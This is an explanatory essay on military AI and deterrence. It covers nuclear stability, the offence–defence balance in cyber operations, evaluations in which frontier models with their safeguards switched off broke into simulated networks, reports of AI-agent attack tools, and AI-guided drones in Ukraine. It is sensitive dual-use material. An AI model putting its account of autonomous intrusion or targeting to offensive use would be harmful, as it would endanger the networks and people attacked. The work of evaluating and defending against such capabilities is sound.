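# Military AI and deterrence: strategic stability, the balance of attack and defence, and whether AI researchers should do military work

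## How deterrence works and where AI enters it

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that they would lose too much or be too unlikely to succeed. Governments practised it long before strategists worked out most of the theory, between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were each building a nuclear arsenal that the other could not defend against. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons, and nuclear forces are starting to use some of this software too. Whether AI makes attacks more or less likely depends on which part of an attacker's reasoning it changes.

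### The attacker's calculation

A state can deter an attack in two main ways. In deterrence by punishment, it threatens unacceptable retaliation, for example by keeping missiles ready to hit the attacker's cities. In deterrence by denial, it makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for example by mining its beaches and buying air defences. Denial is useful in wartime, but *Beyond deterrence* (2023) stresses that it also shapes an attacker's thinking before any war starts. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) treats the choice between the two as a budget problem, in which spending on denial raises the chance of beating an attack and spending on punishment raises what the attacker stands to lose.

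The textbook version, as in the reference article *Deterrence theory*, compares two products: the cost of retaliation times its probability, and the benefit of attacking times the probability of getting it. It helps to add the value of doing nothing. An attack then pays if

p × G − r × C > S

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G the gain if it does, r the chance of retaliation, C the harm retaliation would do, and S the value of leaving things as they are.

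If G = 100, p = 0.6, r = 0.5, C = 80 and S = 10, attacking is worth 60 − 40 = 20. This is more than S, so the attacker goes ahead. Better defences that cut p to 0.4 reduce the value of attacking to 0, and deterrence by denial works. If the defender instead makes retaliation more likely, raising r to 0.8, attacking is worth 60 − 64 = −4, and deterrence by punishment works.

Suppose the better defences remain, with p at 0.4 and r back at 0.5, but the attacker comes to believe that its rival is about to strike. It no longer expects peace if it waits, so S, the value of waiting, falls. If S drops to −20, an attack worth zero becomes the better option, even though the attacker is no stronger than before. Much of nuclear strategy is about this case.

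AI could change nearly every term in the formula. More accurate weapons raise p, and better interception lowers it. Software that finds missile launchers lowers r, missile defence lowers C, and the fear that a rival will soon pull ahead lowers S. These terms are all the attacker's own estimates, so AI can also change the outcome by changing what leaders believe, even if the forces on both sides stay the same. The formula leaves out much, including pride, domestic politics, mistakes, and the losses and expense of fighting, but it is good enough for sorting claims about AI.

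### Nuclear forces and stability

Nuclear weapons make C very large. If C is 10,000, G and S are unchanged, and the attack is certain to succeed, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.9 per cent.

Nuclear states therefore put great weight on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. They protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them around on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. A counterforce attack is meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used, and strategists call a completely successful one a "splendid first strike". An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of an opponent's 200 warheads would still leave ten. Sethi (2026) concludes in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that no attacker can be certain of disarming its opponent, even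 with AI, and that this uncertainty keeps the foundation of nuclear deterrence intact.

However, a state needs far less evidence to fear losing its arsenal than its rival needs to be confident of destroying it. A government that sees even a modest chance of that loss may put its missiles on high alert or plan to fire first. Sethi argues that AI that seems to threaten second-strike forces can push states towards such postures, which carry their own risk of accident. This danger looks likelier than a rival becoming confident enough to attack.

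Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first during a confrontation (crisis stability) or to race for more arms over the longer term (arms-race stability). The two can fail together. For example, a state worried that it couldn't retaliate after a first strike may build more missiles so that some will survive, and its rival may see the buildup as preparation for an attack.

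### Offence, defence and the security dilemma

That spiral is an example of the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure of its intentions and sees weapons that could also be used to attack, so it arms in turn. Both states have then spent money without becoming safer.

How badly this goes depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given amount of spending on each side. Where defence has the advantage, a state can protect itself without posing much of a threat to others, and a victim can absorb the first blow. Where offence has the advantage, neither is true. Conquest looks more feasible, whoever moves first gains most, and a defender has to outspend its rival to stay level. Leaders also have less time to find out whether an alarming move was meant as a threat. For these reasons,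 theorists link an offensive advantage to war.

The balance of attack and defence is only loosely linked to whether states go to war, because states also fight over things that have little to do with military technology, and leaders often misjudge the balance. European general staffs before 1914 planned for quick offensives, but machine guns and trenches favoured the defence. AI makes the balance even harder to judge, because the same software can serve attack and defence and satellites cannot count it. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects that AI could alter the balance, but treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies whose military effect also depends on organisation, doctrine and culture. On that view, AI may affect the balance differently in different kinds of fighting. Researchers try to work out some of these effects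 with formal models of attack and defence, which are most developed for cyber operations.

### Five routes from AI to deterrence

AI enters deterrence most obviously through weapons. It can steer a drone through jamming or help write an intrusion tool, and an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such systems change both p and the spending needed to reach a given p.

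AI also helps to find targets. Sethi describes software that combines data from many sensors, picks out correlations that analysts would miss, and links what it finds to a weapon that can reach it. Using such software against mobile missiles or submarines lowers r. But AI also helps to hide these forces. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes AI-generated decoys, false sensor data and underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine. According to the essay, any lead in this contest is likely to be short-lived and hard to measure.

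A leader who gets a clear picture sooner has longer to think, but if both sides speed up, each may feel it has to act before the other does. Faster targeting also leaves less time for a political settlement. Sethi recalls that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly because it gave both governments that time.

AI can also influence the advice leaders receive. A president with sole authority over a decision still relies on information that analysts, and increasingly software, have collected and summarised. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, distinguishes detecting a missile launch from judging whether it is an attack. AI may be good at detection, but judging whether a launch is an attack takes political and military context that the system may not have.

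Beliefs about the other side's strength may matter even if the technology disappoints. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote that AI might destabilise because "it works just well enough to feed uncertainty", a line that Sethi takes up. Progress in AI is hard to observe from outside. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, aircraft with paper filters collected the radioactive traces, but according to the Modern War Institute essay, anything comparable is unlikely to reveal a rival's breakthrough in AI. The essay suggests that doubt about the true balance may drive arms racing and aggressive spying, or may make a would-be attacker hesitate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a state is more afraid of its own attack failing or of being disarmed.

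### What armed forces use AI for in 2026

Public accounts of military AI focus heavily on the United States because its programmes are the best documented. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, divides the department's AI into office work, intelligence and warfighting, and calls warfighting the main focus (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*).

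Office work may well be the largest military use of AI by number of users. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial language models. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists ChatGPT's intended tasks as summarising policy documents, drafting contract papers, and writing internal reports and compliance checklists. The platform was open to about three million people. By September 2026 it had drawn more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), though Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, put the number of heavy users far lower. This office work does not affect deterrence directly, but it gets a very large organisation used to relying on language models.

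The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows much more about intelligence and combat. US forces relied on Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the software overlays satellite images, sensor data and reports on troop positions, flags possible targets, weighs the weapons available and gives a commander a set of options. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system when the war began. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing unnamed sources in The Washington Post, reported that Maven and Claude together produced hundreds of possible targets with coordinates, ranked them by importance and analysed the results after the strikes.

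US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their operations against Iran, which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days. In a video covered by DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Cooper said that AI tools had cut work of hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites a defensive use as well, with an Air Force general crediting AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or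 three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. It is still unclear how much of the campaign's speed was due to AI, because aircraft, munitions and months of planning also contributed, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss the performance of the Maven AI system with Newsmax.

Accounts of what this tempo achieved differ. In May Cooper told Congress that Iran could no longer project power across the region. In late November *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still striking US forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In the calculation, p is the chance of achieving the war's aims, and the rate at which targets are destroyed is only one factor in it. Nor did r fall to zero, since by Cooper's own count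 US and partner air defences had to intercept more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. The comparison with a disarming nuclear strike is rough, because Iran's drones are cheap and numerous, unlike nuclear launchers. Still, the war is evidence against the expectation that AI-assisted targeting will abolish retaliation.

On the first day, a US strike also hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 people, most of them children. It was one of the deadliest US attacks on civilians in decades. The Pentagon has not published its findings. O'Connor summarises media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing procedures can speed up the error.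 Such errors would be far more dangerous in a nuclear warning centre.

### How far AI has entered nuclear systems

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures used to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) says that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Nuclear command and control has used automation since at least the 1950s, when computers were processing air-defence radar data. By the 1970s, US satellites were automatically recognising heat signatures to tell missile plumes from background clutter.

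Newer machine learning is entering nuclear command and control mainly in supporting tasks such as missile warning. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software to combine satellite, radar and other data on possible missile threats, and that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a tool to filter out false missile tracks. If tools like these work, they should help crisis stability, since technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. US commanders and several other governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

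Accounts differ on the momentum behind integrating AI into nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp (2026) said in June that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work continued on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reported that in August the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of the current nuclear modernisation. Both accounts can be true, since Correll's list left open where in the system the AI would go.

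The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the danger lies instead in "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable missiles before anyone fires them. According to the article, the intelligence methods behind the strikes on Iran's leadership are moving into this work. A promise to keep humans in charge of the launch order would not restrict these operations. Software that locates missiles for a conventional strike can lower r, just as software inside the nuclear chain of command can, and the opponent cannot check which missiles the software is meant to find.

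## Cyber operations: does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

A cyberattack exploits weaknesses in someone else's computer systems to steal information, disrupt a service or damage equipment. AI can find these weaknesses for an attacker, but it can also find them for the defender, who then has a chance to repair them first. A model that two Oxford researchers published in 2019 suggests that improving both sides' tools favours one side over the other, and that the favoured side changes as the tools get better.

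### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the offence–defence balance depends on how much the two sides spend in total, as well as on the ratio between them. Some theorists have described the balance as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million should need $6 million against $2 million. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example, an attacker can go round a wall that covers half of a border, so a defender who pays for the other half gets far more than twice the protection.

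To make this precise they use a contest success function, a formula that takes what each side has invested and gives the success that the attacker can expect. Economists apply such functions to many kinds of rivalry, and Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, lists lawsuits and sibling rivalry alongside battles. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's version for software, both sides invest effort in looking for flaws. The attacker's success is the number of "zero days" it acquires, meaning flaws that it knows about and the software's developers and users do not. If a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect

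A × (N − D) / N

zero days. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

As a simplified example, suppose a system has 20 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, so it has 20p(1 − p) usable flaws on average.

With poor tools, at p = 0.1, that comes to 1.8. At p = 0.5 it rises to 5, because the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has missed half of them. At p = 0.9 it falls back to 1.8, because the attacker finds 18 of the 20 flaws but the defender has already repaired nearly all of those.

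Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the line that large ones can fill. The pattern holds only where the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. In missile defence this is probably impossible, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in one another's way. Software looks more promising. In their shorter essay *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects that defenders will one day be able to find and patch every flaw in a given program.

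Defenders may have to get very close to that point before they benefit. If a single flaw is enough to get in, the chance that matters is that of the attacker having at least one. In the example this chance is 85 per cent at p = 0.9, the same as at p = 0.1, and it is still 18 per cent at p = 0.99.

### Slow repairs, unequal budgets and old machines

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. The pattern still holds when they allow for related discoveries and diminishing returns. They also assume that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. This assumption is more fragile, because real organisations can take months to install a patch and some of their machines are too old to accept one. The table adds both problems to the simplified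 example.

| Usable flaws left to the attacker, out of 20 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender repairs every flaw it finds | 1.8 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Defender repairs only half of them in time | 1.9 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Five of the flaws are in systems that nobody can repair | 1.85 | 6.25 | 5.85 |

If the defender makes only half of its repairs in time, the defensive stage never arrives, because each improvement in tools helps the attacker. With perfect tools, the attacker would know all 20 flaws and could still use ten. Old systems weaken the result less than late repairs do, but they would still leave an attacker with perfect tools five usable flaws.

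Unequal budgets can matter even more. Suppose a foreign intelligence service finds 90 per cent of the flaws in a hospital's systems and the hospital finds 10 per cent. The service then has 16.2 usable flaws on average. If the hospital had the better tools and the percentages were reversed, the service would have 0.2. Early access to a strong model therefore helps a defender a lot. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in August 2026, days after delaying its stronger Astra model because of Astra's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

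The defender benefits if, contrary to the assumptions, both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they will if they search with similar tools. With complete overlap, the attacker would have no usable flaws at any value of p. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this overlap might offset the attacker's early gains, so they left the short-run effect of automation open. Evidence from when people did most of the searching suggested little overlap. The researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, and a 2017 RAND study tentatively supported this. Overlap is probably greater now that both sides rely on a small number of AI models.

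### Two forecasts from 2025

In September 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Tipping the Scales*, which sets out the case that AI will favour attackers. The report accepts that AI had helped defenders on balance until then, by letting them automate routine work and respond to attacks in real time, but gives three reasons why this might not last.

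One is the cost of inference, the computing power needed to run a trained model. Older automated tools cost little to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. If the best models are expensive to run, a defender may be unable to afford them for its whole network, while an attacker can concentrate its spending on one part. In the example, the attacker's p would then be higher than the defender's wherever the attacker chose to look.

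CNAS also expects future AI systems to carry out entire attacks without human help. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. CNAS thinks this was because sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which makes them hard to time to suit an army's operations. Full automation would remove much of that delay.

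The third reason is reliability. A defender who puts an unreliable AI agent in charge of a working network risks shutting the network down by mistake, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can tolerate far more failures.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), does not conclude whether AI favours attack or defence overall. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber operations favour attack, nine that they favour defence, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict. Lohn then considered what more advanced AI would change about each, and identified 44 expected effects.

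Part of the reason is that attackers want different things. A criminal looking for any victim who will pay has much better odds than a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. Another part is that "balance" can refer to the expense of attack and defence, the damage done, or the influence gained by making a threat. Lohn counts the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords as a sign that the balance leans further towards offence than people would like.

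Individual effects of AI can also help both attackers and defenders. AI will make digital systems larger and more complex, which gives defenders more to protect, but it may also reduce the number of connections they have to monitor. It can replace people who make known kinds of mistakes, but AI components are often vulnerable themselves. CSET concludes that defenders could gain more than attackers because they can delay and obstruct intruders. This depends on AI reliably doing the work that now overwhelms defenders, and on defenders keeping up as attackers discover flaws faster.

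The two studies differ less than they first appear to. CNAS also says that the outcome is not predetermined, and in both studies it depends heavily on whether defenders can trust their own AI. CNAS correctly expected rapid progress towards fully automated attacks, and evidence of that progress appeared within fifteen months.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get into them unaided. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

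AISI then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one further run cut short by an unrelated fault.

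GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models did original security research during the test, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting attacks. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and one standard protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at first, though the models still had no login details.

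The most important of these conditions is the absence of defenders. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert security team time to notice and stop it, and the test could not measure how often a team would succeed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models could do better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

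Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, called Elite. This fits the more cautious reading of Zero Energy, that the models have improved very quickly but still fail against the hardest targets.

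At $168 a run, a company could have a network of this size searched every week for under $9,000 a year. Searching ten thousand such networks weekly would cost about $87 million a year, which a government could afford. The cost of finding flaws therefore doesn't look like the main constraint on defenders, at least on small networks, which seems to weaken CNAS's argument about inference costs. The argument may still hold for the most valuable targets, because AISI has found elsewhere that agents can solve harder tasks when given more computing power. An attacker who spends heavily on a single target might find flaws that a routine weekly search would miss.

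### Attacks on real networks

State-backed attackers were already using AI before these tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited AI companies' security analyses from the previous year as evidence that state-associated groups were using it to assist their operations.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Most of its report concerns tools that run AI agents against a target. Security professionals designed these tools to test their clients' defences, and attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Recent targets of AI-assisted attacks include the Canadian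 government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers working without them. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

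Defenders are finding far more flaws than before. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

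These reports fit the second row of the table better than the first. Software makers are finding and fixing flaws quickly, but the organisations that use the software must install the fixes, and attackers are getting in through weaknesses that those organisations could have closed. In December, Haigh advised dealing with flaws within hours and taking offline any old system that its owner cannot scan, patch or monitor. Energy companies and others with ageing equipment will find this hard. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* notes that some of their systems were built before anyone meant to connect them to the internet.

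The model also leaves out a large share of real attacks. In the NCSC's annual report, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Neither requires an undiscovered flaw, so a defender could fix all its software and still be attacked in these ways.

For now, attackers seem to have the advantage, at least against poorly defended targets. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects this to last in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. This supports CNAS's point about reliability, which CSET also made a condition of a defensive advantage.

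Defenders do have some time to prepare. In July AISI found that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Defenders with early access to the leading closed models could use those months to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers' tools can find them. But the gap has narrowed; it was six to ten months through most of 2025. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that open models may match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027.

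### What follows for deterrence

Deterrence by denial works on attackers who are afraid of failing, and a failed cyberattack usually costs very little. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at $168 each and 2 per cent succeed, it pays $168,000 for 20 break-ins. Better defences that cut the success rate to 1 per cent would halve the harm but probably wouldn't persuade the attacker to stop. Lohn examines the proposition that successful defence does not discourage attackers in cyberspace. Defenders can still reduce what an attacker gains, for example by keeping backups and isolating damaged systems quickly. Denial should work better against a state that must disable one particular target on the day of an invasion, since a single failure could spoil the plan.

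Deterrence by punishment, by contrast, depends on knowing whom to retaliate against, and attributing a cyberattack quickly and exactly is difficult. AI adds to the difficulty because, according to the FBI, criminals and state-backed groups have used the same attack tool, so identifying the tool does little to identify its user. A state can also work through proxies. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous will put the chance of retaliation close to zero, so the severity of the threatened punishment will hardly matter. Garfinkel and Dafoe, however, mention a suggestion by the political scientist Jon Lindsay that, as investment grows, the costs of hiding and tracing an attack may shift in the defender's favour.

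Cyber weapons are hard to use as threats because they depend on secrecy. A state can parade a missile without weakening it, but if it shows a rival the flaw that would let it shut down the rival's power grid, the rival will repair the flaw. A vague threat reveals no flaw but is easy to dismiss. This limits how useful cyber weapons are for coercion and for deterrence by punishment, which requires the opponent to know roughly what it would suffer.

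AI might loosen this constraint. A state with a model that can find new vulnerabilities on demand can advertise the model without revealing the vulnerabilities. Every government can already see from AISI's results roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a small network with nobody defending it. But a rival with a similar model could use it to search its own systems for vulnerabilities, so such a threat may not stay credible for long.

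Cyber weapons also stop working once defenders fix the flaws they exploit. Using a flaw tends to reveal it, and defenders may find it before it is used. Governments are believed to stockpile zero days, and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, used four. If defenders fix 5 per cent of the remaining flaws in a stockpile each month, slightly more than half are left after a year. If AI raises that rate to 30 per cent, about 1 per cent are left.

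A state whose stockpile is disappearing at that rate has a reason to use it early, which would be bad for crisis stability. On the other hand, AI may let attackers replace lost flaws within days. They would then have less reason to rush during a crisis, but also less reason to hold back in peacetime. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether attackers can find new flaws faster than defenders install patches.

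An intruder who is only spying can look much like one preparing an attack, and CNAS fears that attacks at machine speed would leave people little opportunity to calm a conflict. The record so far is fairly reassuring. Cyber conflicts have escalated within cyberspace but not yet out of it, according to another of the propositions Lohn examines. That restraint would be hardest to maintain if a country found an intruder in its nuclear command and control, or perhaps in the AI project it was counting on to stay ahead of its rivals.

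## Drones in Ukraine: attack, defence and conventional deterrence

Drones have become the main weapon of the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The war is a harder test of claims about AI than a simulated network, because the enemy keeps adapting. However, most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials or companies that sell the equipment, and both have reasons to report success.

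### What AI does in an attack

Demand for AI in drones comes largely from jamming. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by video over a radio link, while a long-range drone follows satellite navigation. Radio noise can block both the radio link and the satellite signals.

Long-range drones can navigate without satellite signals by using a camera. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the camera picks out roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software compares them with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position.

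Near the target, a neural network marks objects that look like tanks, guns or soldiers. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the usual range for recognising targets in combat had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre. Recognition software still misses many targets. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that one of the ministry's systems detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in drone video.

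In the last seconds of its flight, the drone locks on to the image of the target and steers itself. Many Russian jammers protect only a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, so a drone that locks on from further out can keep steering towards it after losing the pilot's signal. Self-steering also removes the radio delay of two or three seconds that makes moving vehicles hard to hit.

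CSIS found that this guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) prices one mass-produced guidance module at $50 to $100. If a drone costs $1,500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs $10,000. Adding a $100 module and raising the hit rate to 75 per cent reduces the cost per hit to about $2,100.

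The CSIS figures come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and a "hit" means landing within a reasonable radius. The most skilled pilots were already hitting 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help. A trial in September 2026 provides somewhat firmer evidence. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, tested whether drones from seven companies could fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Drones from six of the companies did this at least twice in three attempts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). Brave1 also said that hits using AI guidance had risen tenfold since January.

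Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which 10,000 were AI-enhanced. By 2026 it was using more than 10,000 Hornets, a loitering munition that can fly more than 200 kilometres, in a single season. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that most of the Hornet strikes over three months used AI guidance and targeting.

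The Ukrainian ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on each target. That is hard to reconcile with how Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, describes the Hornet drone in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). He says Ukraine launches hundreds of them towards a rough area and uses AI to direct them on to Russian targets "as they find them". If no person chooses the specific target, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. CSIS had found no such weapon on the battlefield a year earlier.

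### What AI does in defence

Defenders first have to detect a drone. Ukraine uses radar, cameras and a network of about 14,000 microphones, which cost $400 to $1,000 each, according to Lrytas' *„Le Monde“ išaiškino, kodėl ir kokią dronų strategiją pasirinko Rusija* (2025). In a similar system called Zvook, AI recognises a drone's sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and reports it within 12 seconds. Software then combines the reports into tracks that one crew can hand to the next.

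Interceptor drones are small, fast quadcopters that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. Ukraine's security council says the country made 100,000 of them in 2025. Ukraine built them to stop the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that Russia manufactures as the Geran. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) reports that interceptors destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv in February 2026.

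AI's contribution to those kills is less clear. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes interceptors whose machine vision took over in the final stage, so operators only had to launch them towards the target. But the commander of one leading unit told Military Times that its pilots mostly flew manually because the AI features sometimes "just aren't working". A New York Times report, reposted by JL (2026) in June, counted only dozens of AI-assisted hits on Shahed-type drones since November, whereas interceptors destroyed more than 1,500 drones of all types in February alone. Until mid-2026, therefore, AI probably helped more with detection than with interception.

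Russia responded with jet-powered drones. Its launches of faster drones rose from about 450 in June 2026 to 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. Existing interceptors could not catch these drones from behind but could still attack them head-on, which at those speeds requires software that can calculate the drone's path precisely. When the Ukrainian military tested new interceptors in July, several crashed into fields and forests.

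| Period in 2026 | Propeller drones stopped | Jet drones stopped | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring peak | about 95% | – | Kyiv Independent |
| Late September | – | 57% | President Zelensky |
| October | 89% | 66% | Ukrainian General Staff |
| 22–28 November | 91%, including decoys | 77% | Ukrainian General Staff |

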